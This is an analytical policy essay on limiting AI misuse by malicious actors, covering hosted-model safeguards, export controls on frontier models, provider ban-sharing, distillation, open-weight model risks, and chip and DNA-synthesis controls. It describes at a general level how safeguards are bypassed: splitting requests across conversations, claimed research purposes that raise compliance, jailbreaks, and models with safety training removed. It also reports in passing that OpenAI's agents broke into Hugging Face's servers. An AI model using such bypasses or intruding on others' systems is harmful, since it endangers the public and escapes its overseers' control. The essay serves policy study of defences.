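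Monitoring can reveal when an attacker has divided a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over many conversations. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards give more weight to earlier conversations than before, and that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Staff also look for abuse after the fact and can close the accounts responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks will sometimes interrupt honest work, including defending computer systems.

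Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without restrictions, as Just Security points out. RAND has proposed five levels of protection for weights, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands top-priority operations by the most capable states. A small group would be more likely to bribe an employee or hire criminal hackers, and the third level covers both. But a company that goes no further remains exposed to theft by governments, which might pass a stolen model to a proxy or fail to guard their own copy.

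### Who decides which foreigners get access?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to a handful of partners it had chosen, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use it to find and repair flaws in their software. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of releasing models in stages to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in successive versions to give people time to assess each one.

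The US government took a much larger role in June. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for general use, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company called the order a misunderstanding.

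People still disagree about what prompted the order. Mondaq cites reports that an American company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a different claim, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version without White House permission. The order followed no published standard, and the law professor Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter".

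A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to dozens of companies and partners that the government trusted, according to Mint's *Trump administration rolls back part of Anthropic model ban*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

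Officially, American companies still decide who can use their models. An executive order of 2 June set up a government review of up to 30 days before a model's release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and focused on advanced hacking abilities. But two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story. The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unclear in October whether the framework stops companies from sharing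 models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra under these arrangements in September. It had given the model its highest rating for hacking, "Critical", because with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The general version had strict safeguards. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. OpenAI may not have chosen these testers alone, if CNBC's sources were right. It planned to admit more defenders later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

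A foreign government or company that wants a restricted American model has to persuade the developer, and it can lose access overnight if the US government objects. There are no published criteria to meet and no obvious place to appeal. The European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but doesn't entitle a European power company to use the model to check its own systems.

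The US government has some reason to be strict, since every new user is another account that someone could steal, and it has less power over a careless company abroad. But nationality is a poor test of who is malicious. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender worked in a US Army laboratory and might well have qualified as a trusted user. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some American security firms kept their access to Mythos after the June order while a European agency did not. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence about what these models can do. Governments could instead agree to admit users based on what they defend and how well they protect their accounts.

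### One user, two providers

Governments could start to apply these safeguards internationally by agreeing on a common minimum. They could require every provider of a sufficiently capable hosted model to block a given share of test jailbreaks, check the identity of anyone who uses its dangerous capabilities, keep records for a set time and protect its weights to an agreed level. They would first need a shared way to measure failures. The June dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed scale for judging it. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and RUSI reports that Anthropic and the White House have been working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in models.

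But common standards would not be enough. Suppose a man in Spain spends two weeks asking an American company's model for help with a biological weapon. The company's safeguards block his first five serious attempts, an employee reads the flagged conversations, and the company closes his account. The next day he signs up with a provider in another country that knows nothing about him. If he gets five tries at each of ten providers, he has 50 in total. With the numbers from the earlier example, his chance of success rises from 4% to 35%, even though all ten providers have equally good safeguards.

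To stop him, the second provider would need several kinds of information.

| Information | What the second provider could do with it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| His phone number, payment card or identity document | Recognise him when he opens an account | Privacy law; false or borrowed identities |
| Why the first company banned him, and how sure it was | Decide whether to refuse him, restrict him or watch him | Competition law; the risk of a false accusation |
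| The pattern of his requests | Catch him under another name, or someone else using the same method | Secrecy about weaknesses in the first company's filters |
| Any warning from the police or an intelligence agency | Treat the case as urgent | Classified information; limits on discussing an investigation |

Because the man lives in Spain, EU data protection law would probably apply to both companies. The first would need a legal ground for sharing his details. Preventing a serious crime could be one, but the law also limits what private companies may do with data about criminal offences and sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU. The companies could exchange coded versions of phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. But a computer can try every possible phone number to find the one that produces a given code, so a neutral body might have to hold a secret key and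 do the matching.

Competition law is less of a problem if each company decides for itself whether to turn a customer away. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may be organising an illegal boycott, whereas a company that passes on a warning leaves the choice to the recipient. In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The exemption is poorly suited to warnings about a user who asks about pathogens, and American law can't protect a company from a foreign competition authority.

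Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to remove. If an American intelligence agency identified the man, the first company may not be allowed to pass the warning to a foreign competitor. The company may also be reluctant to describe requests that got past its filters, because the description could help another attacker.

Sharing bans also makes mistakes more harmful. A biologist wrongly banned by one company can use another's model, but a shared list might cut them off from all of them. Suppose providers have 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning mass murder. If monitoring catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else, the shared list would contain 90 dangerous people and about 1,000 innocent ones. Companies would need to review cases carefully before sharing them and give users a way to appeal.

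Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, already share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. Nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies have joined it, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. In 2025, GIFCT's working groups included 178 people from 40 countries, 38% of them from technology companies and 23% from governments, GIFCT (2025) reports. The groups produce guidance but don't exchange information about banned accounts. Fingerprints also work less well for chatbot conversations, because the next attacker will use different words.

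Other channels focus on software flaws. The June executive order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the administration plans an information-sharing centre for AI, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, but it had no Chinese members. An incident channel between governments could carry a few urgent warnings between the Forum's members and Chinese developers, but it would be a clumsy way to pass on thousands of routine bans.

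### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, gives American and Chinese developers a particular reason to distrust each other. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed campaigns in which Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax collected roughly 13 million of them. ChinaTalk also describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, reported in September. Anthropic seems unlikely to send MiniMax or Alibaba a description of the prompts that get past Claude's filters.

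Distillation can help malicious actors even when the company doing it intends no harm. The company copies a model's abilities without its provider's filters and monitoring, and may then publish the result for anyone to download. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's advantage in computing power should give its companies a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts this roughly in half. The estimate is based on little evidence, and Chinese developers also learn from published research and from data they can buy more cheaply after leading companies have used it.

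Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around it. The same checks can help identify malicious actors who use resellers or many accounts. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for safeguards that also protect the public.

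### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once the model's weights are public, the man in Spain can run it himself and no longer needs a second provider. The danger depends on what open-weight models can do, and so partly on how far they lag behind hosted ones.

How far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The average gap on that index was eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

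In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, four to seven months behind the frontier. It covers only hacking, which AISI measured with 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill and with simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate hacking index.

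| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability; best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2; 5 for V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Whole attacks on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability; GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a non-frontier American model released seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. Its 2025 evaluations found a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

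Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

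AISI also warns that its result does not predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When they do, attackers may gain more than the lag alone would lead one to expect. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model could be the first with those abilities that most malicious actors can use.

Open models are already useful for hacking. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. Open models are also cheap to use. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which are both open.

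### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Developers can still train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark gives some idea of how well this works. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, funded the benchmark itself and published it in July 2026, and its director, Adam Hadley, describes the test in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The testers put harmful requests to 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. They graded 2,339 answers, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, and compared what the models offered with what automated web searches could find.

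In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary search. The models refused 57% of requests outright, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the information. They complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting guns.

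Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. France's two Mistral models ranked near the bottom. A careful developer can evidently train an open model to refuse well. But the sample also included two models, both available to anyone on mainstream websites, whose safety training someone had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

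These two altered models do not account for the overall result. Even if every answer they gave counted as meaningful help, the other 25 models would still have given such help more than a quarter of the time, assuming all 27 received the same number of requests.

Hadley calls the results a lower bound because the testers asked each question once, in English, and never persisted after a refusal. They covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. But the benchmark doesn't measure uplift, since nobody tried to use the answers. Its average also includes small models that a serious attacker might ignore, and four closed models are too few to represent all hosted ones. Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers test for this kind of misuse, so it has an interest in persuading them that they need such tests.

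### Why publish the weights at all?

Developers could avoid these problems by keeping the weights of capable models private, but researchers and users would lose a good deal. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's own work. Users of an open model also know that its developer can't change or withdraw it. That assurance became more valuable in June 2026, when the American order shut down Fable 5 worldwide. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

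Countries that can't afford to train a frontier model have the most to lose from restrictions. RUSI lists projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Cheap open models compete with hosted ones, so if trusted access to American models depends on politics in Washington, more governments will choose open models, which have the weakest protection against misuse.

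Open-weight models can help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

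### Choices before release

Developers have few options once they publish a model's weights, so most proposals concern steps taken before release. Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards and publish the results of the attempt, and says he knows of no major open-weight release for which a developer has done so. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he suggests a controlled release or none. This test is sensible because a malicious actor will use the altered model, not the published one.

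*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer releases more as it gathers evidence that the risks are manageable. A developer might first offer the model only on its own computers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. Each stage gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still halt the release. A licence that forbids misuse is no substitute for staged release. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

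Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it, rather than training the model to withhold it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on small models in 2025 and found that the gaps in the models' knowledge survived a good deal of further training on the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them. The method suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

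Websites that distribute models could refuse to host versions without safety training. Hadley also wants companies that run open models for customers to check who is using altered versions at scale. This could catch some serious attackers, because the largest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, need far more hardware than an individual has at home. But attackers can avoid these checks by running smaller models themselves or using a private data centre. Customer checks by cloud providers have similar problems.

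National rules leave most of these choices to developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safeguards before release, and recognises that they can't easily monitor an open model afterwards. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both kinds of model, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. China has since published non-binding guidance that recognises the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI.

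These differences make it easy for malicious actors to choose models with weaker safeguards. Western restrictions alone would do little to stop them, since many of the leading open models are Chinese. According to National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in mid-2026.

The release of Kimi K3 suggests how an international rule might work. Moonshot began offering the model on its own service on 16 July 2026, AISI and CAISI issued a joint assessment of the hosted version on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Hadley reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. British and American officials could therefore test a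 Chinese model without the weights, before its release became irreversible. For models above an agreed level of ability, a common rule could extend the period between hosting a model and publishing its weights from 11 days to a few months. It could also require the developer to keep the weights private if testers in several countries found that the model would substantially help a malicious actor.

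## Can controls on chips and synthetic DNA stop an attack?

A developer can't control how an attacker uses a downloaded model, but the attacker still needs computer chips to run it and DNA to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The United States restricts who can buy the most advanced AI chips, and many companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences.

### Who can buy or rent advanced chips

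Since 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China or to companies with headquarters there, wherever those companies operate. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Such controls are practical because very few companies can make these expensive, specialised chips and frontier developers need thousands of them, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

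The chip controls target rival states, and the US government has loosened some and tightened others. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began judging licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. They also require the buyer to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

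Chinese companies could also rent chips in a third country. The bureau had earlier advised that the export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because it was a service and the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule, published on 19 November 2026, that now requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from one of the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

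The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may face a legal challenge because the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it lacked that power.

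None of this would stop the man in Spain mentioned earlier, whom an AI company banned for asking about biological weapons. The rules for companies from restricted countries don't apply to him, and he needs far fewer than 750 chips.

Identity checks on all cloud customers would come closer to stopping an attack. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking. The November 2026 rule is instead based on who owns the customer. Even a full identity check would not reveal what a customer intends to do with a few rented chips, though it could help the police find that customer afterwards.

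Location verification can detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data centres track their own chips, and a bill introduced in Congress that year, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. A government could use these checks to learn that a chip sold to Malaysia was now in China, but not that a chip still in Malaysia was running an attacker's model.

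Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required this for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that chips perform), but President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds can miss models that are trained efficiently. By the figures Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half of the EU's threshold.

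### Training a model and running one

Chip controls can keep a small group from training a frontier model, but they can do little to stop it from running one, because running a model takes much less computation than training it.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations for every parameter it uses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, so a token takes about 10^11 operations. A million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, take about 10^17 operations. The largest published estimate for training a model is about 5 × 10^26 operations, five billion times as many as generating a million tokens with V4-Pro.

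An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming it reaches 40% of that during training, the largest training run would take about 53 years on 750 H100s, the most that a restricted company can rent from one data centre without anyone needing a licence. On 16 H100s, it would take about 2,500 years. But the same 16 chips, working on many requests at once, would produce a million tokens in about ten minutes even at 1% of their maximum speed.

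Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed to running a large model, because the computer has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters even though it uses few of them at a time. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them would be enough, with memory left for the computation. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Eight of the newer H200s would also be enough, and if each rented for $4 an hour, a week would cost about $5,400.

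An attacker can even run the model without AI chips. A general-purpose server with a terabyte of ordinary memory could hold it, but would have to read about 25 gigabytes from memory for every token. At 400 gigabytes a second, the server would produce at most 16 tokens a second and take about 17 hours to produce a million. That is too slow for a business with many customers, but it may be fast enough for a single attacker who is willing to wait.

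Setting a limit low enough to prevent this would be very hard. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That ban is far stricter than any current law, but a private owner could still run a model of this size under it.

Chip controls may still reduce misuse indirectly. If only a few companies can train frontier models, governments have fewer developers to persuade or regulate before a dangerous capability spreads. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, so slowing their training could also delay when malicious actors can download models with a given capability. But after four years of controls, the best open models trail the frontier by only about four to seven months, and nobody knows how large that gap would be without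 the controls.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely buy DNA online. They send a company the sequence they want, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and receive the molecule by post. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this step the main point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material.

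In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his own check orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, institution and purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms, so most customers notice little.

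Companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006, a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not checked the order properly. Leading manufacturers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers in the same way. Its members include large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI. Gammack, whose company supports the consortium, nevertheless calls it largely an honour system.

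The International Organization for Standardization published the first globally negotiated standard for such screening, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. No country has to adopt it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, tries to make screening easier for companies that can't develop their own system, mainly through a tool called the Common Mechanism. IBBIS chose Switzerland partly so that the tool would not appear to belong to any one country.

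Screening is far from universal. Of more than 700 known providers, only 69 publicly show that they screen, according to IBBIS data in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the count gives a tiny firm the same weight as a global manufacturer. But researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of rules and money rather than opposition.

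### Which countries require it?

No country that Mehta and Hopkins discuss has a law in force that makes every provider screen.

| Country | What the rules would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Make researchers with federal life-science funding buy from certified suppliers | Issued in November 2026; full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Make every provider screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
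| New Zealand | Make providers screen | Bill stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| United Kingdom | Advise providers and customers on screening | Published in 2024; voluntary |
| China and India | No national policy | Some large Chinese companies screen voluntarily |

The American policy is the strictest that any government has issued so far. Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software that a federal standards agency has tested. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that approved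 software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

However, a malicious actor is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would require these suppliers to screen. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening in June 2026. Signing was easy for the AI companies because other companies would do the screening.

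A full American screening law could have a large effect abroad. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. An attacker could still buy from the suppliers that fill the other half.

### What screening can and can't catch

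DNA screening works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a hosted model, an altered open-weight model or a textbook. It therefore still protects people after a dangerous model's weights become public, when the safeguards on hosted models no longer help. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon lists screening the people who seek advanced synthesis tools among the promising ways to make misuse of biology easier to control.

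Many attacks don't require synthetic DNA. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which is a chemical, and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters used bacteria that occur in nature. Screening DNA orders helps most against someone who wants a pathogen that is hard to get any other way, such as smallpox or an engineered virus.

Screening also misses some of the orders it is meant to catch. In one test, researchers posed as an organisation with no laboratory and ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, and the pieces were enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. A company that sees only one part of a project may have no reason for alarm, so companies would need to compare suspicious orders to recognise the whole project. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China discourages companies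 from doing so.

AI could make detection harder because design tools can produce sequences that keep a dangerous function but look unlike anything in the databases. Major providers have updated their software in response, but in later tests it still had trouble detecting short pieces of redesigned sequences. Designing a sequence that works is difficult, so the risk comes more from skilled attackers than from beginners.

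An imperfect system can still deter people if they don't know where its gaps are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of companies screening by 2030 and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a company at random would have a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen would order from one of them.

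Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. The new American policy may work against this, because grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could learn which ones are not. But the policy also makes a failed attempt riskier, because the screening services will report flagged orders directly to the FBI or other authorities. Someone whose chatbot refuses a request, by comparison, can usually try again within seconds.

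### Which control does more against one attacker?

| | Chip controls | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can stop a small group from training a frontier model, but not from running a downloaded one | Can block some routes to biological weapons, whichever model the attacker used |
| Cost to lawful users | High for companies in restricted countries; paperwork for data centres | Small for most customers; delays for some who study pathogens |
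| Ease of checking | Fairly easy for large data centres, which need thousands of chips and a lot of power; hard for a few chips | Fairly easy for known suppliers, because inspectors can place test orders; harder for machines in private laboratories |
| Dependence on worldwide adoption | Low while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips | High, because an attacker may need only one careless supplier |

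For a government worried about a single malicious actor, DNA screening is the better investment. Some attackers have to buy synthetic DNA, but none need chips in the quantities that the chip rules cover. Screening costs money, and Gammack says that companies that screen lose orders to those that don't. But Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that promote screening, cite studies from the UK and the EU that found the benefits could justify the costs. Making screening compulsory for every supplier would also remove the advantage of skipping it.

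The two controls need different kinds of cooperation. The United States can do a lot to control chips with help from a few countries that make them or the equipment for them. DNA screening depends more on the suppliers with the weakest checks, so rich countries would gain from paying for software and training in countries whose suppliers don't screen. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting those suppliers on basic checks, because demanding the most advanced methods immediately could drive them away.

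### Why hacking has no similar checkpoint

A cyberattack consists of instructions sent over the internet, using the same kinds of computers and connections as everyone else, so a hacker doesn't have to order anything comparable to a pathogen's DNA. Software is also easy to copy, so a supplier who refuses to provide a hacking tool can't stop someone else from passing it on.

The chips that run the attacker's model are the closest thing to a checkpoint, and a large attack would need more of them. Running 1,000 copies of the model at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would take 5 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 50 H100s running at a tenth of their maximum speed. That is 7% of the limit in the November rule, and many legitimate businesses rent as much. An attacker might also use other people's machines without paying, much as OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

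## Can the United States and China cooperate against misuse?

An attacker who wants one of the most capable AI models will probably use an American or a Chinese one, so if only one of the two countries had strict safeguards, the attacker could still use the other's models.

In his reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng argues that the United States and China can cooperate more easily on preventing misuse by third parties than on military or economic matters. The two governments fear the same attacks, and they don't have to resolve their past disagreement about whether AI could escape human control.

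The United States and China have more reason to cooperate against the misuse of AI for biological weapons than for hacking. Neither government gains if a terrorist starts a pandemic, but both have intelligence services that break into foreign computers. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to those services, so each government will hesitate to describe what its best models can do.

### What the unofficial dialogue proposes

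The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Chan makes three proposals in an essay written for the dialogue.

The first is a common set of safety guidelines for releasing models, meant to stop safety arbitrage between the two countries. The guidelines would include limits on what models will produce about hacking, chemistry and biology. They would work best for hosted models. For open-weight models, they would have to cover what developers test before publishing the weights.

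The second is to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as their prompts, patterns of behaviour and likely aims. The two countries have shared some information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though Chan acknowledges that this cooperation was limited. Details about a suspect are probably easier to share than prompts, which can reveal weaknesses in a company's filters.

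The third is a hotline for emergencies. Chan's example is a group that attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from another. A hotline would let the two governments work out where the attack came from before either retaliates. It helps only once an attack has begun, whereas the guidelines and the shared information could prevent one.

Qi Haotian, another member of the dialogue, sets three conditions for such proposals to work. Governments should focus on specific dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. They should start small, and they should not hold back countries that need AI for their development.

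The two governments could start small by each adopting the same basic safeguards at home while their regulators hold limited technical exchanges. This would not require a treaty or an inspection agency. Either government could quietly stop enforcing its rules, but the other could often detect this by sending test requests to that country's models.

Zheng thinks a deal between only the United States and China would leave attackers free to use the least regulated systems elsewhere. He wants the two governments to revive official talks with a focus on non-state actors, agree on a few uses of AI that neither will tolerate, and then take those limits to regional forums and the United Nations. The talks have since resumed, though without that focus.

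Michael O'Hanlon, the sceptic in the group, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He suggests that China and Taiwan will need to find a way to coexist that both can accept. The smallpox programme succeeded without the United States and the Soviet Union settling their main dispute, but sharing intelligence about attackers requires far more trust than vaccinating people did.

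### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel, and the two governments arranged official talks in Geneva for May 2024.

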